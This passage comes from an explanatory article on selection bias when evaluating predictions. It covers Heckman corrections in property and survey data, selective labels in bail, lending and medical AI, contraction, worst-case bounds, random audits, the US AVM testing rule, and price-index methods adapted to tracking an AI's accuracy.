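Commercial property gives weaker results. Haurin describes a study of NCREIF properties with 3,138 sales and 27,254 yearly records of properties that did not sell. Between 1984 and 2001, prices grew by 0.76% a year in an index of sales, and by 0.52% after Heckman's correction. This difference adds up to about 4% over the period, before any adjustment for how easy it was to sell each year. The two indices had a correlation of 0.95.

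Munneke and Slade (2000) examined offices around Phoenix, Arizona, in *An Empirical Study of Sample-Selection Bias in Indices of Commercial Real Estate*. They found selection bias in their price equation, but correcting for it did not significantly change the price indices.

These two findings are compatible because an index measures changes, so a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. In the invented example, selection adds 4.8 points when 6% of buildings sell. If only 3% sold the following year and the correlation stayed at 0.2, selection would add 5.4 points, and an index would be wrong by only 0.7 points. Munneke and Slade's reassuring result about indices does not carry over to scoring an AI, because the AI's average error is a level and the whole 4.8 points stay in it.

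Selection can distort a price index if the mix of assets that sell shifts with the economy. Haurin's research with Gatzlaff in 1997 and 1998 found that selection could bias house price indices, and that the bias varied with economic conditions. *Sample Selection Bias in Estimating Housing Sales Prices*, which uses Heckman's procedure, also reports that selection significantly affects estimates of house price growth.

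None of the property, art or venture studies could check its corrected figure against the truth, because nobody knows what the unsold assets would have fetched. Korteweg and Sorensen tested their method on simulated data and recovered the right answers, even when the random errors did not follow a bell curve. But in those simulations, the chance of a valuation depended on value in the way the method assumes.

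### A test against known answers

Surveys have the same problem as sales, since people choose whether to answer. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) uses a Statistics Norway survey about work during the 2020 COVID-19 lockdown. The agency had invited a random sample of adults and could link all of them to official records, including those who never replied. The researchers could therefore apply each correction method to the participants' data alone and compare the result with the true average for everyone invited.

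Participants' work outcomes differed substantially from those of non-participants, and adjusting for recorded characteristics reduced the differences only slightly. Methods that allow for unrecorded differences, including selection models based on Heckman's, also did badly. Some gave very wide ranges that contained the true value, while others gave narrower answers that were far from it.

The survey had the ideal instrument because Statistics Norway had randomly varied the payment it offered people, which affected whether they took part but not their working lives. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) also gives randomised payments as an example of a variable that changes response rates without changing the responses.

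Yet higher payments brought in people who were even less like the non-participants than those who took part for less money. As participation rose, the sample moved further from the truth, so extending the trend would have increased the error. Dutz and colleagues found two kinds of non-participants. Some saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it, and the two groups' outcomes differed from participants' outcomes in opposite directions. A model with a single hidden tendency to take part cannot represent both groups. When the researchers used the timing of reminder emails to add a second tendency, the estimates became narrower and closer to the truth.

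Buildings could easily have the same structure. Some owners list a building and reject the bids, while others never consider selling. The AI might overvalue the first group's buildings and undervalue the second's. A correction that uses a single correlation would merge these two opposite errors.

### What could shift the chance of a sale without affecting the AI's error

Korteweg and Sorensen used the time since a company last raised money. A company rarely needs new funds a month after a round but probably does after a year or two. If investors set each value using everything they know, including the date of the last round, the next change in value should be unrelated to that date. The art study applied the same reasoning to the time since a painting last sold. Korteweg and Sorensen acknowledge that they cannot test whether investors are this rational.

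This variable suits changes in value better than an AI's errors. If the AI relies partly on the last sale price, its information about a building gets worse as the years pass. Owners may have renovated in the meantime, so the AI may undervalue buildings that last sold long ago. The time since the last sale would then affect both the chance of a new sale and the gap. Other candidates have their own weaknesses:

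| Candidate | Why it affects the chance of seeing a price | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last sale | Owners seldom resell at once | The AI's data also become outdated |
| A loan or fund reaching its end date | The owner must repay lenders or investors | A rushed seller may accept a lower price |
| A death or divorce | The family has to divide its property | The sale may be rushed, or the building neglected |
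| A payment to owners, offered at random, for reporting a price | More owners report | Those who respond to money may differ from both other groups |

Random payments are the most promising option where a price exists but the overseer cannot see it, as with undisclosed sale prices in Texas. Suppose all 1,000 buildings have sold. The overseer offers to pay a random half of the owners for reporting their price, and 60% of them do, compared with 20% of the rest. The two-group calculation from earlier now has a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of 15, because it uses 400 prices and the two groups report at very different rates. The same approach could work for an AI that rates business plans, if companies know how their plans turned out but rarely tell anyone.

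Payments would help much less with buildings that have not sold. A bonus large enough to make an owner sell might also change the price the owner accepts, which would change the gap.

No one appears to have published an attempt to correct an AI's record with a variable of this kind. The nearest evidence is about which machine valuations get tested. In *Machine Learning, Human Experts, and the Valuation of Real Assets*, Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to value paintings, using data on 1.1 million offered at auction between 2008 and 2015. The network's valuations helped explain which paintings sold, even after allowing for the auction houses' own estimates.

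If paintings that the network values low are less likely to sell, an overseer who scores only completed sales will see too many of its mistaken low valuations and too few of its correct ones. When a low valuation is correct, bidding may stop below the seller's minimum, leaving no sale price to confirm it, whereas a painting valued too low sells at a price that shows the error.

An overseer without a suitable instrument can still calculate how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. For the 60 invented sales, each 0.1 of correlation moves the estimate of the AI's average signed error by 2.4 percentage points. If the overseer thinks the correlation lies between 0 and 0.2, the 95% interval for that error runs from −7.8% to +3%, instead of from −3% to +3%. An overseer unwilling to assume any range for the correlation can only compute worst-case bounds, which are wider still.

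If the correlation were above about 0.13, the AI's average error would be more than 3%, even if the average error among the sold buildings were exactly zero. At a correlation of 0.13, buildings with a gap 12 points above average would have a 7.5% chance of selling in a year, and those with a gap 12 points below average would have a 4.5% chance. The 60 sale prices can't show whether a difference of that size is plausible, but a property broker could probably judge.

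## When the decision under review determines which outcomes appear

A judge at a US bail hearing affects which outcomes can be observed, unlike the AI that valued the 1,000 invented buildings, which did not choose which of them would sell. The judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The court can learn whether the defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so a judge who jails people needlessly leaves no record of the mistake.

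### Selective labels in lending and medicine

Lenders face the same problem with the applicants they refuse. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it one-sided feedback in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with Onesided Feedback*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all applicants.

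Medical researchers have called this problem verification bias since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of AI that looks for acute heart disease in electrocardiograms, points out that a patient's characteristics, a doctor's judgment and the available resources affect who gets a definitive test.

Suppose 1,000 patients have chest pain and 100 of them have a blocked artery. An AI flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Doctors test all 170 flagged patients and a random tenth of the other 830. That tenth is 83 patients, two of whom have a blocked artery. Among the tested patients, the AI flagged 80 of the 82 with a blocked artery, or 98%, although its true detection rate is 80%. It also flagged 90 of the 171 without one, or 53%, although its true false-alarm rate is 10%.

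If the tested, unflagged patients were chosen at random, an analyst can correct both figures by counting each of them ten times. But doctors rarely choose patients at random. If they picked the 83 who looked most ill, and eight of those had a blockage, the same correction would lower the detection rate too far, to 80 / (80 + 80), or 50%.

### When the AI's own score decides

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* describes a lender that scores each applicant with a model and approves those who reach a cutoff. The scores then determine which data the lender can use to test or retrain the model.

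When a decision determines which outcomes appear, some errors can go undetected. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose predicted risk of default is below 20%. If its AI puts freelancers' risk at 10% when it is really 30%, the bank approves them, sees the defaults and can fix the model. If the AI puts their risk at 30% when it is really 10%, the bank refuses them all and never sees that most would have repaid, so the error can last indefinitely. As the bank retrains the AI on approved loans, the remaining errors will tend to be overestimates of risk.

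*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions to get a single answer from such data. First, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of producing an observed outcome. Human judges may violate the first assumption because they see things that nobody records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. An AI that approves loans using a fixed cutoff satisfies the first assumption if the records include all its inputs and nobody overrides it. But it violates the second because applicants below the cutoff never get a loan, so nobody can observe whether they would repay it.

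### The contraction method

Human decision-makers disagree with one another, which gives an overseer one advantage. An article co-written by the economist Emily Leslie cites a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received cases at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use such differences to test a model. Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient decision-maker, whose cases have the most outcomes, and removes the released defendants whom the model ranks as riskiest. Suppose an overseer wants to know how many defendants would miss court if a model decided whom to jail and released 80% of them:

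1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Judge L heard 100 cases and released 90 defendants, of whom 18 failed to appear in court.
2. Rank those 90 defendants by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove enough of the riskiest to reach the target. Judge L had already jailed ten people, so the overseer removes ten more. Suppose six of these ten had failed to appear.
4. Divide the remaining failures by all the cases that Judge L heard. That gives (18 − 6) / 100, or 12%.

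Suppose Judge S, who is stricter, released 80 of 100 similar defendants and 15 failed to appear. The model's 12% looks better than Judge S's 15%, but with 100 cases each, the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The overseer never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the method only adds people to those Judge L jailed.

That restriction also means that the method can't test a release rate above Judge L's 90%, and that 12% is the failure rate for Judge L and the model combined. Suppose the model alone would have released six of the ten people Judge L jailed. To keep its release rate at 80%, it would have jailed six more of the people Judge L released, including two who failed to appear. The known failures would fall to ten, but the six newly released people could add up to six more. The model's own failure rate would then be between 10% and 16%, a range that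 includes Judge S's 15%.

Contraction also assumes that cases reach judges at random. If Judge L mostly hears minor cases, the comparison with Judge S is unfair. The decision must also affect only whether we see the outcome, not what the outcome is. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) applies contraction to salespeople, who give up any chance of a sale when they end a call. It assumes that staying on the line doesn't affect whether the customer buys, but persistence may win some customers over.

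Contraction doesn't work where all decision-makers agree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no outcomes exist for that group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests using the experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing outcomes. This passes on the experts' knowledge if their agreement comes from expertise, but also any mistake they all make. If every judge followed the same AI, they would no longer disagree, and contraction would be impossible.

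### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and randomly divided the rest, training a gradient-boosting model on 80% and testing it on 20%. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict failure to appear, the only risk New York law lets bail judges consider. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those failed to appear.

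Judges released almost half (48.5%) of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may think jail so harmful that they knowingly release people who will probably miss court.

To test that explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who differed in leniency. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, which judge a defendant got depended mainly on who was working, and defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had only set a lower limit on acceptable risk, all its additional jailings could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them did.

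| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Increase in jailing rate | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, with the same increase in jailing | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Model, with the same reduction in failures | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

One objection is that the most lenient judges might be unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants from things the data don't record. The model would then get credit for their skill. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict failures among those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions should have been too low, but on average they were about right.

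The study's larger claims need a stronger assumption, that defendants whom judges jailed would, if released, have failed to appear at the same rate as similar defendants whom judges released. In a simulation where the model made every decision, failures to appear fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by 42.0% with no more failures. The simulation needed the assumption because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed. The assumed rates would be too low if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo, an example Kleinberg and colleagues give.

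They therefore tried an extreme assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would jail would fail to appear if released. The model still kept 58.3% of its reduction in failures and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, which amounts to about 14% fewer failures or 19% fewer people in jail. Even this test relies on the model's predictions for the share of defendants at each risk level whom the most lenient judges would release.

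Another objection is that judges may have other goals, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. In the simulation, ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Under the ranking, 90.1% of jailed people were from racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9% under the judges. These results answer the most obvious versions of the objection, but judges may have goals that the data don't measure.

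The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that when judges overruled an algorithm's bail recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and most did no better than random.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because that figure is a minimum, some of the other 80% may also make such mistakes.

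Random assignment can also help to estimate what jailed defendants would have done on average. Researchers measure how misconduct changes from stricter to more lenient judges, then extend that trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this method to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants in New York, including those in jail. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. However, extending the trend can mislead. In the Norwegian survey, it would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

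### What remains without assumptions

An overseer can also calculate the range of possible answers without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. An estimate counts as good if it is within 10% of the price the building would sell for. Among the 60 buildings that sold, 36 estimates were good. The share of good estimates across all 1,000 buildings could therefore be anywhere from 3.6% (36 of 1,000), if none of the estimates for the 940 unsold buildings were good, to 97.6% (976 of 1,000), if all of them were.

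These worst-case bounds are 94 percentage points apart because 94% of the buildings didn't sell. They have no margin of error, since the overseer knows the 60 results and allows for every possible result among the rest. Without further assumptions, the overseer can narrow them only by observing more outcomes.

A share always lies between 0% and 100%, but an average may have no natural limits, so the overseer must assume a limit on individual errors before bounding the average signed error. If no error could exceed 50% in either direction, and the 60 known errors average zero, the average for all 1,000 buildings could be anywhere from −47% to +47%.

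Modest assumptions about the unsold buildings narrow the range considerably. One is that they are no easier to value than the sold ones, so at most 60% of their estimates are good. Another limits how far the odds of a good estimate can differ between the two groups, as Mansouri did with hidden outcomes. The odds among sold buildings are 36 to 24, or 1.5. If the odds among unsold buildings are between half and double that (0.75 to 3), then between 43% and 75% of their estimates are good.

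| Assumption about the 940 unsold buildings | Possible share of good estimates among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% to 97.6% |
| At most 60% are good | 3.6% to 60% |
| Between 40% and 80% are good | 41.2% to 78.8% |
| Odds are between half and double those of the sold buildings | 43.9% to 74.1% |
| Odds are at least half those of the sold buildings, and at most 60% are good | 43.9% to 60% |

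None of these assumptions would let the overseer certify that at least half of all the estimates are good. To do that, the overseer would have to assume that the odds of an estimate being good are at least 65% as high for unsold buildings as for sold ones. The overseer can ask people who know the buildings whether that is realistic.

Bail outcomes can also be bounded. Based on the New York figures, between about 11% and 38% of defendants would have failed to appear if judges had released everyone. The lower bound assumes that every jailed defendant would have appeared, and the upper bound assumes that none would have.

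Differences between judges can narrow such a range. In the contraction example, Judge S's 80 releases and 15 failures leave a range of 15% to 35%. Judge L's 90 releases and 18 failures leave a narrower range of 18% to 28%. If cases reach the two judges at random, Judge L's range also applies to Judge S's defendants, apart from sampling error. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives conditions under which the most lenient decision-maker provides the best lower bound.

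### Random audits

A random audit replaces assumptions about the missing cases with evidence from a sample of them. The overseer picks 100 of the 1,000 buildings at random, whether or not they have sold, and pays independent appraisers to value them as of the date of the AI's estimates. If the AI's estimates for 60 of those 100 buildings are within 10% of the appraisals, the estimated share for all 1,000 is 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. The 60 sales also gave 60%, but without further assumptions about the unsold buildings, the share for all 1,000 could have been anywhere from 3.6% to 97.6%.

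The 10-point margin doesn't include errors in the appraisals. Suppose the AI's errors and the appraisers' errors both follow bell curves, and the appraisers' errors have a standard deviation of 8%. If the two sets of errors are independent, about 74% of the AI's estimates are within 10% of the buildings' actual values, because the appraisers' errors account for some of the gaps between the estimates and the appraisals. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the AI and the appraisers rely on the same nearby sales, the figure is about 53%. Uncertainty about the appraisals therefore matters about as much as the sampling error.

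Appraisers should not see the AI's estimates, because the estimates might influence them. A second appraisal of some buildings would show how much appraisers disagree, though not the errors they share. Later sale prices would help, but only about six of the 100 buildings are likely to sell within a year.

Some owners may refuse to let an appraiser in. If ten refuse, and 54 of the other 90 estimates are good, the share of good estimates across all 100 buildings is between 54% and 64%, before accounting for sampling error. Even in the worst case, a few refusals create far less uncertainty than 940 missing prices.

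The overseer can also check some kinds of building at a higher rate than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 buildings are half-empty offices, where the AI may do badly. A simple random sample of 100 would include only about ten of them. The overseer could instead draw 40 half-empty offices and 60 other buildings, then count each office 2.5 times and each other building 15 times. If 16 of the 40 and 42 of the 60 estimates are good, the share for all 1,000 is (16 × 2.5 + 42 × 15) / 1,000, or 67%. The overseer also learns that the AI does much worse on half-empty offices, where 40% of its estimates are good, than on other buildings, where 70% are.

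Mansouri gives a related rule for spending a limited budget on uncovering hidden outcomes. The rule ranks groups of cases by how much their outcomes would reduce ambiguity about a model's risk per unit of cost, and the budget goes to the highest-ranked groups first.

### The cost of creating outcomes

A property audit costs mainly money, because an appraisal doesn't change the building. To audit a bank's AI, the bank has to lend to some people the AI would refuse. Suppose the AI would refuse 1,000 applicants a year and the bank approves 50 of them at random. If 20 default, the estimated default rate among all 1,000 is 40%, plus or minus 14 points. If each default loses $5,000, the audit costs $100,000, less the interest from those who repay.

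Information about outcomes can be more useful at the start, when it can improve many later decisions. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out how best to balance the losses from learning against the later benefit. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between applicants, the decision-maker should start with a lenient cutoff and make it stricter as outcomes accumulate.

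Randomizing decisions can harm people as well as lose money. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused the loan. Releasing high-risk defendants at random would show how well a bail algorithm works, but it would harm victims who never agreed to take part. Jailing low-risk defendants at random would harm them and reveal nothing, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

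An overseer can reduce the harm by auditing only small loans or applicants just below the cutoff. The results then apply only to those cases, and the overseer has to use bounds for the rest. For example, if the audit leaves out a tenth of all applicants, worst-case bounds for them add 10 percentage points to the range for all applicants.

Some decisions are too serious for any such audit. Doctors, for example, could hardly choose treatments at random just to test an AI. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. The study uses standard accuracy measures where the outcome is certain. Where it is uncertain, the study compares the AI's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened,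 and describes those guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

### A US rule that requires random testing

US law already requires random testing for some automated valuations. According to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), six federal agencies adopted a rule that took effect on 1 October 2025. It covers mortgage lenders, and firms that turn mortgages into securities, when they use AVMs to value a borrower's main home. They must have policies and controls designed to:

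- give strong grounds for trusting the estimates
- stop anyone from manipulating the data
- keep conflicts of interest to a minimum
- make "random sample testing and reviews" compulsory
- follow the laws against discrimination

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the first four requirements are identical to those in the underlying statute, and that the agencies added only the fifth. The rule therefore requires "random sample testing" without setting a sample size, schedule or maximum error, or specifying whether the benchmark should be a sale price or an appraisal.

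The agencies left these choices open on purpose. Some commenters asked for fixed standards for testing and validation, but most preferred flexibility. The agencies decided that different lenders need different controls, and that a more prescriptive rule "would become unmanageable over time" as the technology changes. They point lenders to existing guidance on AVMs and other models. Lenders may hire outside testers but remain responsible for complying with the rule.

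The most important open question is which valuations to sample. A lender could draw a random sample from its completed home-purchase loans and compare the automated valuation model's (AVM's) estimates with the sale prices. But if a low valuation leads the lender to refuse a loan and the sale falls through, that valuation never enters the sample. Some AVMs use asking prices, which would make them look accurate on homes for sale. One commenter asked for guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information at all. A more informative sample would draw on all AVM estimates used in lending decisions, including refusals, and use independent appraisals where there is no sale price.

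Commenters warned that many community banks and credit unions make too few loans for meaningful statistical tests of whether an AVM discriminates. Small samples also limit accuracy tests. A lender that randomly checked 30 estimates and found no gross errors could not rule out a gross-error rate of nearly 10%. Small lenders that use the same AVM could combine their samples if they used the same benchmark and definition of an error.

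The proposed rule also excluded AVMs that lenders use only to monitor loans they have already made, and the agencies adopted the proposal largely unchanged. Most of the homes behind those loans are not for sale, so a random audit may be the only way to check the AVMs' valuations.

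## Building an index from scattered sales

A random audit shows how good an AI's estimates were on one date. To tell whether the AI is getting better or worse, an overseer needs a series of results, but each period brings outcomes for a different set of cases. Economists have the same problem when they track the value of all the buildings in a city, because different buildings sell each year. They use a price index, a series that tracks the value of a whole group of assets using the few that sell in each period.

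The average sale price is a poor index. Suppose a market has small buildings worth $2 million each and large ones worth $10 million, and 30 of each sell in the first year, at an average of $6 million. Every building then loses 10% of its value, but the average price rises to $7.2 million in the second year because 15 small and 45 large buildings sell.

### Repeat sales

A repeat-sales index avoids this by using only buildings that have sold at least twice, so that it compares each building with itself. If a building sells in year s and again in year t, then

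ln(second price / first price) = b(t) − b(s) + error

where b is the logarithm of the index in each year. A regression finds the values of b that best fit all the pairs. Here are three buildings, with the index set at 100 in 2022:

| Building | First sale | Second sale | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022, $10 million | 2024, $12 million | 20% |
| B | 2022, $10 million | 2023, $11 million | 10% |
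| C | 2023, $20 million | 2024, $21 million | 5% |

Building A's sales imply an index of 120 for 2024, while sales of B and C together imply 115.5. The regression estimates the index at 111.4 for 2023 and 118.5 for 2024.

At the end of 2023, however, only building B had sold twice, so the index for that year would have been 110. The 2024 sales raised the 2023 figure to 111.4. Building A rose 20% over the two years and building C only 5% in the second, which suggests that prices rose more than 10% in the first. Repeat-sales indices are revised in this way for as long as buildings keep reselling, because each new pair of sales is evidence about every period between its two dates. The revisions may also tend to go in one direction, because the first pairs come from owners who resold quickly, perhaps after renovating, and may not be typical. An overseer who uses such an index to adjust sale prices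 should record which edition they used.

The repeat-sales method assumes that a building has not changed between its two sales. Haurin describes a hybrid that relaxes this assumption by adding some of the building's features to the regression. A more basic limitation is the shortage of buildings that have sold more than once. One US house price index drew on 17 million valuations, but Haurin considered repeat sales impossible in practice for the commercial property databases of the time. If each of the 1,000 invented buildings has a 6% chance of selling in any year, only about 32 will have sold at least twice after five years.

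### Hedonic regression

Hedonic regression can use every sale, because it explains prices by the features of the buildings:

ln(price) = a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + … + b(t) + error

Each coefficient a measures how much a feature adds to the price, and b(t) measures the remaining effect of the year. The example of small and large buildings needs only one feature, size. The regression shows that large buildings cost five times as much as small ones in both years, and that prices for each size fell by 10%. Analysts can instead run a separate regression for each year and use each one to price the same typical building.

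The index's accuracy depends on the list of features. If a third of the buildings sold in the second year had refurbishments that added 15% to their price, and the records didn't mention them, the index would show a fall of about 6% instead of the true 10%. Correcting for that kind of selection requires a model of which buildings sell, and a suitable instrument for that model is hard to find.

### Sale prices divided by appraisals

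A third method lets an appraisal stand in for the list of features. If every building has an appraisal from the same base date, the index is

average (price / appraisal) this year ÷ average (price / appraisal) in the base year

For example, if the ratios of sale price to appraisal average 1.02 in the base year and 0.93 a year later, prices have fallen by about 9%. An appraiser who is always 10% too low doesn't distort the index, because a constant bias cancels out. But a bias that differs between types of building distorts the index when the mix of sales changes. If the appraiser undervalues offices by 10% but values shops correctly, and offices go from half of all sales to all of them, the index rises by about 5% even if prices haven't changed.

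*A Quarterly Transactions-Based Index of Institutional Real Estate Investment Performance* (Fisher, Geltner and Pollakowski, 2005) builds an index from sales of the NCREIF properties. The paper regresses the logarithm of each sale price on the logarithm of the building's latest appraisal, plus a term for each quarter. Because managers update the appraisals, the quarterly terms mainly measure how far prices have moved from the appraisals. The regression then estimates a price for every property in the database, sold or not, and the index follows those estimates.

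Their prototype fell after the 1987 stock market crash and the September 2001 attacks, when the appraisal-based NCREIF index showed no loss. They take this as a sign that their index's extra movement makes sense. But a noisy quarterly index falls in many quarters, so matching some of the falls to bad news is weak evidence.

### Averages of appraisals

The simplest index adds up the appraised values of all the buildings in each period and divides by the total for the period before. It covers the whole stock, so it doesn't matter which buildings sell. Its weakness is the lag already seen in individual appraisals, which doesn't average out because appraisers tend to lag together. A common model of the lag is

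reported value = α × current value + (1 − α) × last reported value

where α is the weight on new evidence. Suppose α is 0.4, and values fall from 100 to 90 and stay there. The first report is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 100 = 96, a fall of 4%. The total fall appears as 6.4% in the next report and 7.8% in the one after. Economists call this smoothing. It makes a market look calmer than it is and delays its turning points.

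Rearranging the formula reverses the smoothing:

current value = (reported value − (1 − α) × last reported value) / α

The first report then gives (96 − 60) / 0.4 = 90, which is correct. But the analyst has to know α and assume that it stays the same from one period to the next. The table shows what happens when the true α is 0.4 and the analyst assumes a different value.

| Period | True value | Reported value | Recovered, assuming α = 0.3 | Recovered, assuming α = 0.5 |
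|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 96.0 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 93.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 90.7 |

If α is set too low, the recovered series shows a 13% crash and then a rebound, neither of which happened. Undoing the smoothing also magnifies errors. When α is 0.4, a one-point error in a single report moves the recovered value by 2.5 points in that period and by 1.5 points in the opposite direction in the next.

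One way to estimate α is to assume that true changes in value are unpredictable. Any correlation between one year's reported change and the last must then come from smoothing, and it equals 1 − α. In Haurin's figures for 1984 to 2001, that correlation is 0.80 for the NCREIF index, which would make α about 0.2. The index's annual changes have a standard deviation of 5.2%, and reversing the smoothing with that α would raise it to 15.7%. An index of actual sale prices for the same properties has a standard deviation of only 9.6%, so the true changes were probably somewhat correlated from year to year, although 18 annual figures are too few to be sure. Fisher, Geltner and Pollakowski call these techniques "somewhat ad hoc or mathematically complex", which was one reason for building an index from sales instead.

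### Why prices and sales fall together

Sale prices also lag, because in a slump fewer buildings sell, and those that do tend to be the ones for which somebody still pays close to the old price. The share of NCREIF properties sold each year and the annual growth rate of property values both fell from 1990 to 1992. The share sold then rose until 1997, and the growth rate rose until 1998.

Fisher, Gatzlaff and colleagues (2003), in *Controlling for the Impact of Variable Liquidity in Commercial Real Estate*, explain this with a model of buyers and owners. A building sells if the highest price a buyer would pay meets or exceeds the lowest price the owner would accept, and the sale price is the midpoint between these two limits. When bad news arrives, buyers lower their limits faster than owners do, so fewer buildings sell.

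Suppose a typical buyer would pay $9 million for one kind of building and a typical owner wants $10 million, so only unusually keen buyers and unusually willing owners trade. Buyers then cut their limits by 10%, to $8.1 million, and owners cut theirs by 4%, to $9.6 million. The midpoint falls by about 7%, from $9.5 million to $8.85 million, and fewer buildings sell because the gap has widened.

A constant-liquidity index measures how far prices would have had to fall for buildings to keep selling as easily as before. In this example the fall is 10%, because owners would have had to match the buyers' cut. In the model, the index is the buyers' valuations. Nobody observes these valuations directly, so the economists infer them from sale prices and from which properties sell.

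Haurin, who worked on the study, gives these results for the NCREIF properties and, for comparison, for property companies listed on the stock exchange:

| Index, 1984–2001 | Average annual change | Standard deviation | Correlation with the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisals | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.80 |
| Sale prices | 0.8% | 9.6% | 0.08 |
| Sale prices, corrected for selection | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.07 |
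| Constant liquidity | 1.2% | 12.1% | 0.09 |
| Listed property companies | −0.1% | 13.0% | 0.10 |

All the indices of property values showed similar long-run growth, but they differed in how far they swung and when they turned. The index based on listed companies usually turned first, followed by the constant-liquidity index, the sale-price index, and then the appraisal index. At a major turning point, the last index could trail the first by several years.

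The constant-liquidity figures depend on the model, including its assumption that buyer and owner split the difference. In their later paper, Fisher, Geltner and Pollakowski say that other assumptions gave either similar or less plausible results.

How an overseer should score the AI depends on what it was asked to estimate. If it was asked what a building would fetch within a normal selling time, an AI that cut its valuations by 10% in the example was right, even though sale prices fell by only 7%. If the overseer scored it against those prices, its valuations would seem about 3% too low.

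### An index of an AI's accuracy

To track accuracy instead of value, the overseer replaces each price with a score, such as an absolute error or a Brier score. Each of the four constructions then has a counterpart:

| Price index | Counterpart for accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat sales | Score two versions of the AI on the same cases | Few cases may be shared |
| Hedonic regression | Explain each score by the case's features and the period | Records may omit what makes a case hard |
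| Price-to-appraisal ratio | Compare each score with a reference forecaster's on the same case | The reference may change |
| Average of appraisals | Average the AI's own confidence, or an AI judge's ratings | No outcome enters the index |

The raw average fails here for the same reason the average sale price does. Suppose the AI's absolute error averages 20% on half-empty offices and 8% on other buildings in both years. If six of the 60 buildings sold in the first year are half-empty offices, the overall average is 9.2%. If 18 of the 60 sold in the next year are half-empty offices, the average rises to 11.6%, and the AI appears to have got worse. The overseer can fix this by weighting each group by its share of all 1,000 buildings, and keeping those weights the same every year. Half-empty offices make up a tenth of the buildings, so the index is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 8% = 9.2% in both years.

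The mix of questions can affect forecasting scores far more than the choice of model. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model, though seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found a similar pattern when they tested older Claude and Qwen models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The four Claude models' overall Brier scores ranged only from 0.183 to 0.192, but one of them, Opus 4.1, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport.

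### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench, the running test of AI forecasters, has to deal with this because each new model answers the questions that are open when it arrives. Its scores are therefore adjusted for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

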